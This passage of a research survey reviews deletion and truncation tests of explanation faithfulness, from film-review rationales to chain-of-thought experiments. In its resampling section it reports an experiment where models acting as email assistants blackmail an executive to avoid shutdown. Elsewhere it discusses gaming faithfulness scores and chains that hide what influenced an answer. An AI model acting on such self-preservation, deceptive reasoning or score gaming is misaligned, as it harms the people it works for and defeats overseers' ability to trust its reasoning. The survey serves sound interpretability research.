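If a rationale gives the real reason for a prediction, removing it should weaken the prediction. Suppose a program labels a film review "negative" and selects "the acting was terrible" as its rationale. An experimenter can delete those four words and run the program again. If the program is just as confident as before, it probably based the label on something else. This test doesn't rely on human judgments of the rationale, which Jacovi and Goldberg had ruled out as evidence of faithfulness.

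Researchers developed the deletion test for extractive rationales between 2007 and 2020. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues used a similar test on chains of thought, deleting sentences that the model itself had written.

### Deleting words from the input

Deletion was at first a way to train classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had an annotator highlight the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that justified a positive or negative verdict. They then made "contrast examples" by deleting one highlighted phrase at a time. A good classifier should be less sure of its verdict on the contrast example, because some of the evidence is missing. For a positive review *x* and its contrast example *v*, they therefore trained the classifier to satisfy

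score(*x*) − score(*v*) ≥ μ

where μ is the smallest acceptable gap. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews without the highlighted phrases, and others on the highlighted phrases alone. Both did worse than classifiers trained on full reviews, and those trained on the phrases alone did worst. These comparisons resemble the later tests of faithfulness, but they measured how useful human rationales were as training data, and no model explained its own predictions.

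Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied deletion to trained networks. They erased one word at a time and measured the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label. In film reviews, words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the largest effects. Some words had negative scores, meaning the network gave the correct label a higher probability without them. One was "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a very positive review.

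They also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the network's label. A text of only 20 words has more than a million possible subsets, so they trained a second network to choose the deletions. It earned a reward when the label changed, and a larger one for removing fewer words. The removed words served as the rationale.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used erasure to test an existing kind of explanation, whereas Li and colleagues had used it to produce explanations. An attention layer gives each word or sentence a weight, and researchers often read a high weight as a sign of importance. Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the rest of the classifier. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither deletion changed the decision of one type of network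 tested on four datasets.

Serrano and Smith found this surprising, since these networks typically assigned weights to ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy is probably part of the explanation. A question about sports may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the classifier can lose any one of them. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. If a ranking puts the most important items first, this should take few removals. They also tried ranking items by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. In ten of 16 networks, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is only a noisy guide to importance.

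Serrano and Smith also measured changes in the network's own decision, whether or not it was right. This is a better test of faithfulness than Li and colleagues' scores for the correct label, because a faithful explanation has to account for wrong decisions too.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues turned deletion into two standard scores for the ERASER benchmark, drawing on Zaidan's contrast examples and on work by Yu and colleagues from 2019. Write *x* for the input, *r* for the rationale and *j* for the label that the model predicts from the full input. *m*(*x*)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to that label. Then

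comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*x* without *r*)ⱼ

sufficiency = *m*(*x*)ⱼ − *m*(*r*)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the model's prediction falls when experimenters delete the rationale, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when they delete everything else. A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

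For the invented review "The photography is lovely, but the acting was terrible", a model might give the label "negative" a probability of 0.90. If the rationale is "the acting was terrible", deleting it might lower the probability to 0.30, while keeping only those words might give 0.85. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the rationale does well on both. If the rationale were instead "the photography is lovely", deleting it might raise the probability to 0.95, and keeping it alone might lower the probability to 0.10. Comprehensiveness would then be −0.05 and sufficiency 0.80, and the model would clearly not have relied on those words for its label.

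Many explanation methods score every word instead of selecting a passage, so someone has to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues avoid depending on a single cutoff by repeating the deletion test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. If the probability falls by 0.02, 0.08, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70 respectively, the average is 1.50 ÷ 6 = 0.25, because their formula also counts a fall of zero when nothing is deleted. A method gets a high average if removing the words it ranks first causes most of the fall.

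DeYoung and colleagues also scored random rankings as a baseline. On e-SNLI, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.081, attention weights were only slightly better at 0.105, and LIME scored 0.437. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, so it should do well on a test that makes similar changes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention agreed with human highlights far better than LIME did, but deleting the words attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence less. The drops on BoolQ were all small, so this is only weak evidence that the more plausible ranking was less faithful.

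DeYoung and colleagues didn't apply comprehensiveness and sufficiency to systems whose predictor receives only the selected words, because they regarded those systems as faithful by construction. They also left out the free-text explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E and used only the highlights. The two scores have no obvious meaning for a free-text explanation written after the answer, since its words were never part of the input. A model does read its chain of thought when answering, so deletion tests can be applied to it.

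### Early answering and adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter language model trained with human feedback to be a helpful assistant. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks on which they expected reasoning to help. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences. After each chain, they prompted the model for the single most likely answer.

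Early answering cuts the chain short:

1. Take a finished chain and record the answer the model gives after it.
2. Delete the whole chain and ask for the answer again.
3. Repeat with only the first sentence in place, then the first two, and so on.
4. Count how often each shortened chain leads to the same answer as the full one.

In Lanham and colleagues' illustration, a chain of thought for 5! first writes it as 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 and then gives the product, 120. When the chain is cut off after the first sentence, the model answers 50, so the second sentence affected the answer. If the model had answered 120 with and without the second sentence, they would have taken this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

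Adding mistakes gives the model a corrupted chain. A second language model rewrites one sentence to include an error, and the original model then continues the chain from that sentence and answers again. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model must find the share of the population that owns at least four. The original chain multiplies the two percentages and gets 7.2%. When the inserted sentence gave 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The model had evidently used the false number, even though the right one was still in the question. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible.

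Both tests produce a curve that plots the share of matching answers against the share of the chain left intact. The *area over the curve* is the area between this curve and the line at 100%. It is zero if the answer never changes, and larger if the answer changes often or settles only late in the chain.

Here is an invented case for early answering with four-sentence chains:

| Sentences kept | Answers that match the full chain | Gap to 100% |
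|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.00 |

Each added sentence covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. If straight lines join the points, the average gaps over the four quarters are 0.55, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. Their mean, 0.325, is the area over the curve. Lanham and colleagues calculated an area for each length of chain and averaged the areas, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

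Their results varied greatly from task to task:

| Task | Type of question | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | Factual questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 |
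| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks. On AQuA, the answer rarely became final before the last two sentences of the chain. AQuA consists of the algebra problems that Ling and colleagues had collected. Of the eight tasks, it best fits their claim that the rationale produces the answer.

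Adding mistakes gave a higher score than early answering on every task. This may be because a false step can steer the model toward a particular wrong answer, while a missing step leaves it to work from the question. The two tests ranked the tasks in almost the same order, differing only on MMLU and HellaSwag. Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model relies more on its chain of thought when it can't solve the problem without one, and they investigated this by comparing models of different sizes.

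### How closely the old and new tests match

| Test | What the experimenter changes | What the model still has | Evidence that the explanation matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Deletes the rationale | The rest of the input | Probability falls |
| Sufficiency | Deletes everything except the rationale | The rationale | Probability holds |
| Early answering | Deletes the end of the chain, or all of it | The question and any earlier sentences | Answer changes |
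| Adding mistakes | Corrupts a sentence, after which the model rewrites the rest | The question and the altered chain | Answer changes |

Comprehensiveness is most similar to early answering with the whole chain deleted. In both, the experimenter removes only the explanation and checks whether the model's output changes. Early answering also cuts the chain at several points, much as ERASER averages over several fractions of words removed, although ERASER removes the most important words first and early answering always cuts from the end.

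Keeping only the first few sentences resembles a sufficiency test in that it checks whether part of the text is enough, but the question remains in the prompt, so the model may not need those sentences at all. A strict sufficiency test would give the model only the chain. Wiegreffe and colleagues' pipeline did this with free-text rationales, but Lanham and colleagues' two tests do not. The desired result is also reversed. In ERASER, a short rationale that is enough for the prediction gets a good score, whereas in early answering, an opening that is enough for the answer suggests that the model didn't need the sentences after it.

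ERASER only deletes text, so it has no counterpart to the adding-mistakes test, which needs text that makes a claim the model could use, such as a false percentage. Early answering and adding mistakes also record only whether the answer changed. If an answer's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.55 but it remained the most likely answer, ERASER's score would reflect the fall, while the early-answering result would stay the same.

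The most important difference is what the tests delete. ERASER deletes input words, which may be evidence that the model can't get elsewhere. Once "the acting was terrible" is deleted from the review, nothing else in it mentions the acting. Lanham and colleagues delete or alter text that the model wrote and then reads. That text usually contains only what the model worked out from the question and its own knowledge, and the model may be able to work this out again without writing it down. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the model didn't need the written step, but it may still have needed the calculation that the step describes.

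### Testing single steps

By 2025, reasoning models were writing much longer chains, and researchers wanted to know which steps mattered. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a method close to early answering. They measured the probabilities of the possible answers after every step and found that the most probable answer typically changes several times before it stays fixed. The final change is sharp, often happens in a single step, and comes well before the chain ends. Later steps don't change the probability of the final answer. Stopping at this point shortened the chains by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

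Early answering is less reliable for finding out which step led to the answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 chains, averaging 144 sentences, from a reasoning model on ten difficult mathematics problems. When they made the model answer after each sentence, calculations changed its answers most. But a plan in sentence 10 might lead the model to make the decisive calculation in sentence 80. If the model has to answer right after sentence 10, it hasn't yet made that calculation, so the plan would seem to have had no effect.

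Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, and compared the final answers. They excluded continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning, since these don't show what happens without the sentence. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to backtrack, affected the final answer more than calculations did. Du and colleagues also used continuations and found that relatively few steps are consequential.

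Bogdan and colleagues also ran a test close to Serrano and Smith's, which had set attention weights to zero. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how this changed the model's predictions for later sentences. The results correlated only modestly with those from continuations (0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while continuations also include effects that pass through the sentences between them.

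Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, came closer to ERASER's pair of scores. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how this affects the probability of the model's final answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well, to see whether it is sufficient. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

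score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a step checks a result that the model has already found. Altering the check might lower the probability of the answer from 0.97 to 0.96 if the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.50 to 0.15 if they are altered too. The effects are 0.01 and 0.35, so the score is their average, 0.18. A test of necessity alone would measure only the first effect and miss almost all of the step's influence.

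Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains and asked it to answer again, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly made it less accurate. This is good evidence that the score identifies text the model can do without. But Zhao and colleagues ask for an answer right after the step, so the score may miss the value of a plan, as Bogdan and colleagues' forced answers did.

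*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering a single step often has no measurable effect, so it tests groups of steps. Serrano and Smith had moved from single attention weights to sets of weights for the same reason. The paper also searches for a core set of steps that still supports the correct answer. This resembles Li and colleagues' search for the smallest set of words, except that they looked for words whose removal would change the model's decision.

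*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) formally defines sufficiency and necessity in terms of the probability of a correct answer. A chain is sufficient to the extent that it leads to the correct answer, and a step is necessary to the extent that the answer would be wrong without it. These definitions are useful for shortening chains but less useful for testing faithfulness, since a step can be a real reason for the model's answer even when that answer is wrong.

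### From changed answers to the structure of reasoning

When a step is corrupted, the answer can stay the same because the model ignores the error or because it notices and corrects it. The area over the curve does not distinguish between these cases. Jia and Mu (2026) tried to do so in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. They describe this as complementary to Lanham and colleagues' work, mentioning early answering and step removal, but it closely resembles Lanham and colleagues' adding-mistakes test.

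Jia and Mu used only questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly. The inserted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%. They had used different kinds of errors for different datasets, so they ran further experiments to check whether this explained the pattern. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, about 16 times as often as on GSM8K. Difficulty for the model therefore seems to matter much more than the kind of error. Lanham and colleagues had suspected something similar when they explained the high scores on AQuA.

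The distinction between ignoring and correcting an error was less reliable. Jia and Mu used another language model to classify the continuations that did not end in a wrong answer, and the share it classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on its instructions. The share of wrong answers did not depend on these instructions, so their main result is unaffected.

Other researchers intervene on the model and leave the text unchanged. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) estimates a step's influence by changing selected parameters of the model and measuring how its confidence in the answer changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into many features that researchers treat as concepts. They identify the features that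 are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. They then remove these shared features and subtract:

Δ*p* = *p*(answer) − *p*(answer without the shared features)

This test applies the comprehensiveness subtraction to the model's internal features. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing random ones. But the overlap between the two sets of features barely predicted the size of the drop, so finding the same concepts in both runs isn't enough to show that they drive the answer.

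Wang and colleagues considered only cases in which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain. Deleting the whole chain does not change the answer in these cases, so the reasoning would be classified as post-hoc under early answering. Wang and colleagues allow that the chain might still be faithful if it draws on the same concepts as the direct answer. In Siegel and colleagues' terms, such a chain could have explanatory faithfulness without causal faithfulness.

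Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, test whether each step depends on the earlier steps given as its support. They draw a graph of which steps are needed to derive which others. Suppose that, in this graph, step 5 follows from steps 2 and 3. If step 4 helps predict what the model writes in step 5, beyond what steps 2 and 3 provide, the model depends on something outside the stated support. They divide the sum of all such dependence by the total dependence on earlier steps to get the unfaithful share of the chain.

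A chain can therefore score badly even if every sentence affects the answer. Early answering would show that such a chain matters, but not that the model was using the steps differently from how the text describes. But Liu and colleagues' score depends on the graph, and someone or something has to judge which steps really support which. In their experiments, unfaithfulness at the answer was correlated with uncertainty about the answer, but not consistently with whether the answer was correct.

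## What can deletion and truncation tests not show?

Deletion and truncation tests compare a model's output on a text with its output on an altered version. Researchers treat the difference as evidence about the model's reasons, but other factors can also cause or hide a difference. Critics of the tests for rationales identified most of these problems between 2018 and 2023, and nearly all of them also affect the tests for chains of thought.

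### Unfamiliar inputs

A model learns from complete sentences, so its behavior on fragments may be a poor guide to how it processes normal text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the word that seemed least important to a model, as long as its prediction stayed the same. One model was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a passage on the inventor. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People scored about 32 on the shortened reading-comprehension questions, compared with 81 on the full ones.

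The word "did" would score well as a rationale on a sufficiency test, at 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, where lower is better. Yet no reader could tell from that word what the question was. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training does not teach models to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained models to be uncertain about shortened texts, reading-comprehension questions could be cut only to 4.97 words on average, compared with 2.27 before, and accuracy on normal questions did not fall.

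A model can also fail on an unfamiliar input that still contains the information it needs. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network that classified 76.68% of photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels contained most of the necessary information, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

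Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed *remove-and-retrain*. In every training and test image, experimenters remove the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest. They then train new networks from scratch and measure their accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the method has found informative pixels. Many popular methods did no better than random. But the new networks may learn to use evidence that the network being explained ignored, so the procedure measures which pixels are informative about the label, and only indirectly which ones the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in the scores, related to how blurry the importance maps are.

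In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagreed with the usual account of the problem. They argued that, for a given trained model, deleting the words undoubtedly caused the change in the prediction. But people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on an input unlike anything in that data, the prediction depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the experimenter "deletes" a word by replacing it with a placeholder. Every importance score then depends on the model's prediction for the placeholder, about which the model has learned nothing.

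Their remedy changes how the model being explained is trained. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label and only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, and explanation scores often became much worse. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness of the best rationales found by random search fell from 55.78 to 31.62 on a scale of 100. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get when the altered texts are unfamiliar to the model, because it is easier to find words whose removal sends its confidence to an extreme. However, a developer has to adopt this training in advance, so it can't help with a model that already exists.

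A chain of thought that stops halfway, or that contains a sentence from another source, is also unusual. It is probably less unusual for a language model than the question "did", because these models are trained on very varied text. But Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that the source of an inserted sentence matters a great deal. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant discovers that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might prevent this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, at influential points in the reasoning.

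Sentences written by the researchers, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. The researchers then used *resampling*. They had the model continue its own chain many times from the chosen point and kept the continuations that expressed the intended idea. These continuations had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated blackmail entirely. The model's immediate plans changed about as often after handwritten sentences (65% of the time) as after resampled ones (67%), so the influence of the handwritten sentences seems to have faded later in the chain.

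So unfamiliarity made the photographs' missing pixels look more important than they were, and the inserted sentences less important. The mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted came from a second language model, so their results may understate how much the chain matters. Resampling is the best available answer to this problem, because the model could have written every altered chain itself, but it takes a lot of computation. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each sentence in their main analysis, and they consider the method better suited to later study than to live monitoring.

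### Scores that rise while the explanation stays the same

Someone can raise a model's score by making it behave differently on fragments than on full texts. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, trained a detector to distinguish full texts, rationales alone, and texts with the rationale deleted, and placed it in front of an ordinary classifier. The classifier handled full texts as usual, but the combined system gave the original label 100% confidence when the input was only the rationale and 0% when the rationale was missing.

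If the classifier's confidence in its label for the full text is *c*, comprehensiveness can be at most *c*. Sufficiency, reversed so that higher is better, can be at most 1 − *c*, so their total can be at most 1. For rationales based on attention weights, the trick raised the total from 0.07 to 0.80 on film reviews and from 0.04 to 0.75 on BoolQ, without changing the classifier's accuracy. With the trick, even randomly chosen words reached 0.77 on film reviews, about twice the 0.37 that LIME's rationales achieved without it.

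Training the scoring model on fragments does not solve this problem. EVAL-X, another method of scoring rationales, uses a separate model trained on texts with random words missing. It was meant to catch rationales that secretly encode the label, but Hsia and colleagues showed that simple codes could achieve the best possible score. For example, a system can choose a period as its rationale for every positive text and a comma for every negative one.

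A model could game early answering in the same way. If it recognized a shortened chain, it could deliberately give a different answer, which would raise its area over the curve although its normal reasoning had not changed. This matters more if developers start training models to do well on such tests. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training language models for consistency, including between their chains of thought and their behavior. They acknowledge that a model might satisfy a consistency measure in a degenerate way, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they would combine this training with ordinary rewards for helpfulness.

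Hsia and colleagues deliberately built their system to inflate its scores, so their result does not show that ordinary models have inflated scores. A test can still be informative about a model that nobody has trained to pass it, but it is much less useful for ranking systems whose designers are competing for the highest score.

### Properties of the model in the explanation's score

Human rationales can score badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though people often treat them as the standard for generated ones. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) scored them on six datasets with four kinds of classifier. On five of the datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier overall, than for two much simpler classifiers. Ranking explanations by sufficiency across different models could therefore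 favor the less accurate model.

Some scores were low because the annotator had left out necessary words. For a claim about the year in which the album *No Way Out* appeared, the annotator did not highlight the album's title. Other scores were low because the model could not detect a contradiction that a person could see from the highlighted words alone. For example, when the premise was that a man sits on a couch and the hypothesis was that he is lying on it, an annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying".

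These low scores may be correct, since the model's reason can differ from a good human one. A score is harder to interpret when it depends on what the model predicts with no evidence. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a Wikipedia comment contains a personal attack. Annotators highlighted the attacks, so harmless comments often had no highlighting. The model also predicted "no attack" for an empty text, so the empty rationales for these comments scored as almost perfectly sufficient.

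Carton and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each rationale with an empty one. They define sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in confidence, so that higher is better. The corrected score is

(sufficiency of the rationale − sufficiency of an empty text) ÷ (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

For example, a model's confidence in "no attack" might be 0.90 for the whole comment, 0.82 for the rationale and 0.80 for an empty text. The rationale's sufficiency is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92, which looks high, but the empty text's sufficiency is already 0.90. The corrected score divides the rationale's gain over the empty text by the largest possible gain, which gives 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.2. They corrected comprehensiveness in a similar way. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, removing the rationale had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. This difference disappeared after the correction,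 but similar differences on two other datasets remained.

Chain-of-thought tests have the same weakness. In early answering, the question without any chain corresponds to the empty text. If a model gives the same answer without a chain in 90% of cases, and agreement only rises as sentences are restored, the area over the curve cannot exceed 0.10. The low scores on the easy science questions in Lanham and colleagues' experiment therefore reflect both the model's ability to answer without a chain and the quality of its chains. Two simple improvements are to report the rate of agreement without a chain beside the score and to apply a correction like Carton's. But when that rate is close to 100%, the correction divides by a number close to zero, and we can learn very little about the chain from early answering.

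### An unchanged answer and a second route

In a dispute over attention weights, researchers had already disagreed about what an unchanged prediction proves. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) easily found attention weights that were very different from the ones a trained network had used but led to nearly the same predictions. They argued that if a network would give the same output while attending to other words, its actual weights do not explain that output.

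Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, answered that alternative weights do not rule out the original ones as an explanation. The network computes particular weights and uses them, even if others would have worked. They regarded attention as *an* explanation, not the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the network that computes them and had chosen new weights for each text. The average film review in their data had 179 words, so a great many different weightings could produce the same verdict.

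Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but these weights differed less from the originals than those found one text at a time. They also gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternatives. It also scored higher with the original weights on two of the other three datasets, and equally well with both on the third. So the alternatives were mostly less informative about which words mattered, even though they had produced similar predictions.

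On two news datasets, networks forced to weight every word equally did almost as well as normal ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these datasets because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If changing the attention weights left a prediction unchanged on these datasets, that would show only that attention was unnecessary for the task.

The same reasoning applies to a chain of thought, since a model that can reach its answer without a step may still have used it. The model may also write a deleted step again. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain, and counted the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that formed a plan were harder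 to remove and had more influence.

Removing an idea from the text does not remove it from the model's *parameters*, the numbers that store what it has learned. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove it from there:

1. Choose a question that the model answers in the same way with and without a chain.
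2. Take one sentence of the chain and adjust the parameters so that its main words become less probable in that context.
3. Ask the altered model the question again, without any chain.
4. Start again from the original model for each of the other sentences.

They count the chain as faithful if removing any one sentence changes the answer. They also checked whether the adjustments had damaged the models more generally. The adjusted models gave the same answers as before to about 95% or more of a set of other questions from the same dataset, and their accuracy on MMLU hardly changed.

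The parameter-removal test found more chains to be faithful than the older adding-mistakes test did in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, it found 44% of chains faithful, compared with 18%. The adding-mistakes test may therefore have missed many chains whose content the model did rely on. In three of the other four combinations, the two tests were less than two points apart. In the fourth, Phi-3 on StrategyQA, parameter removal found 22% of chains faithful and adding mistakes found 50%.

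A changed answer is not conclusive either. The last sentence of a chain often states the answer, so making that sentence less probable could change the answer directly. A chain passes if adjusting any one sentence changes the answer, so it could pass even if none of its reasons mattered. The adjustment might also damage closely related knowledge that the 20 control questions for each dataset do not test. The chains that the models wrote afterwards are better evidence. When the answer had changed both with and without a chain, a judging model found that the new chain supported a different answer from the old one in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

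If removing knowledge from the model's parameters does not change its answer, Tutek and colleagues see three possible reasons. The adjustment may have failed to remove the knowledge, the model may have had another valid route to the answer, or the chain may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound. They use only questions that the model answers the same way without a chain, so parameter removal can't test chains that the model needs to reach its answer. Early answering is most informative about those chains, so the two methods are best used together.

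### Disagreement between tests

Jain and Wallace also argued that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of their evidence convincing. But disagreement between two measures does not alone show which is wrong, and there is no independent record of a model's reasons to check them against.

Tests of written explanations also give conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, noted that earlier studies were hard to compare because each had used its own models and data. They ran the existing tests and their own new measure on the same 11 language models and five tasks, and the results differed widely.

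Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that these tests measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness. Each test changes the text that a model receives and checks whether its outputs still fit together. A model could pass by using one internal process to choose its answers and a separate one to write explanations that match them. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified much the same gap when they listed as an unproven assumption the idea that models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Even calling it necessary seems too strong for deletion tests, since a model that used a step may still reach the same answer another way when that step is deleted.

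Some of the disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things. In one kind of test, the experimenter adds a hint to the prompt and counts the chain as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the chain does not mention it. Macar and colleagues collected 40 such chains, in which the hint favored a wrong answer. They copied the opening of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The text of these chains therefore influenced the answer even though it did not mention the hint. The chains would correctly fail a test of whether they disclose the hint and correctly pass a test of whether they influence the answer.

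*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) similarly applies Tutek and colleagues' parameter test to chains that a hint test had classified as unfaithful, and argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even the same kind of test can give different results depending on who or what judges the chains. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) reports that three automatic methods for judging whether a chain acknowledged a hint gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases.

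Some researchers, including Tutek and colleagues, have responded to the self-consistency critique by changing the model's internal processing. Wang and colleagues likewise count an overlap between internal features only as self-consistency, and measure faithfulness by the effect of removing those features. Even then, as Parcalabescu and Frank anticipated, nobody has established how much the processes behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

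## Is reasoning that raises accuracy more faithful than an explanation that does not?

The tests described so far involve altering an explanation and checking whether the answer changes. A simpler piece of evidence is that many models get more questions right when they write out their reasoning first. If the text improves the answers, the argument goes, it must be at least part of the reason for them. This argument doesn't apply to an explanation that has no effect on accuracy.

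The argument has some force, but it leaves two gaps. A model may use a text differently from how a person would read it, and the text may leave out something else that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* calls this second problem incompleteness and distinguishes it from unfaithfulness. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so any account of it in ordinary sentences will lose some of it. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that the statements in a chain generally have a function, and that mentioning a particular influence may serve none. If so, a chain can help a model reach an answer without fully describing what influenced that answer.

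### Explanations before 2022

Before 2022 researchers could rarely cite higher accuracy as evidence that an explanation was faithful, because explanations did little to improve accuracy. A network that Camburu and colleagues trained on SNLI without explanations labeled 84.01% of the test pairs correctly, and one that also explained each label afterward did almost exactly as well. Their pipeline that wrote an explanation first and then chose the label from that explanation alone was about two percentage points less accurate. An answer can therefore depend entirely on an explanation even when the explanation lowers accuracy.

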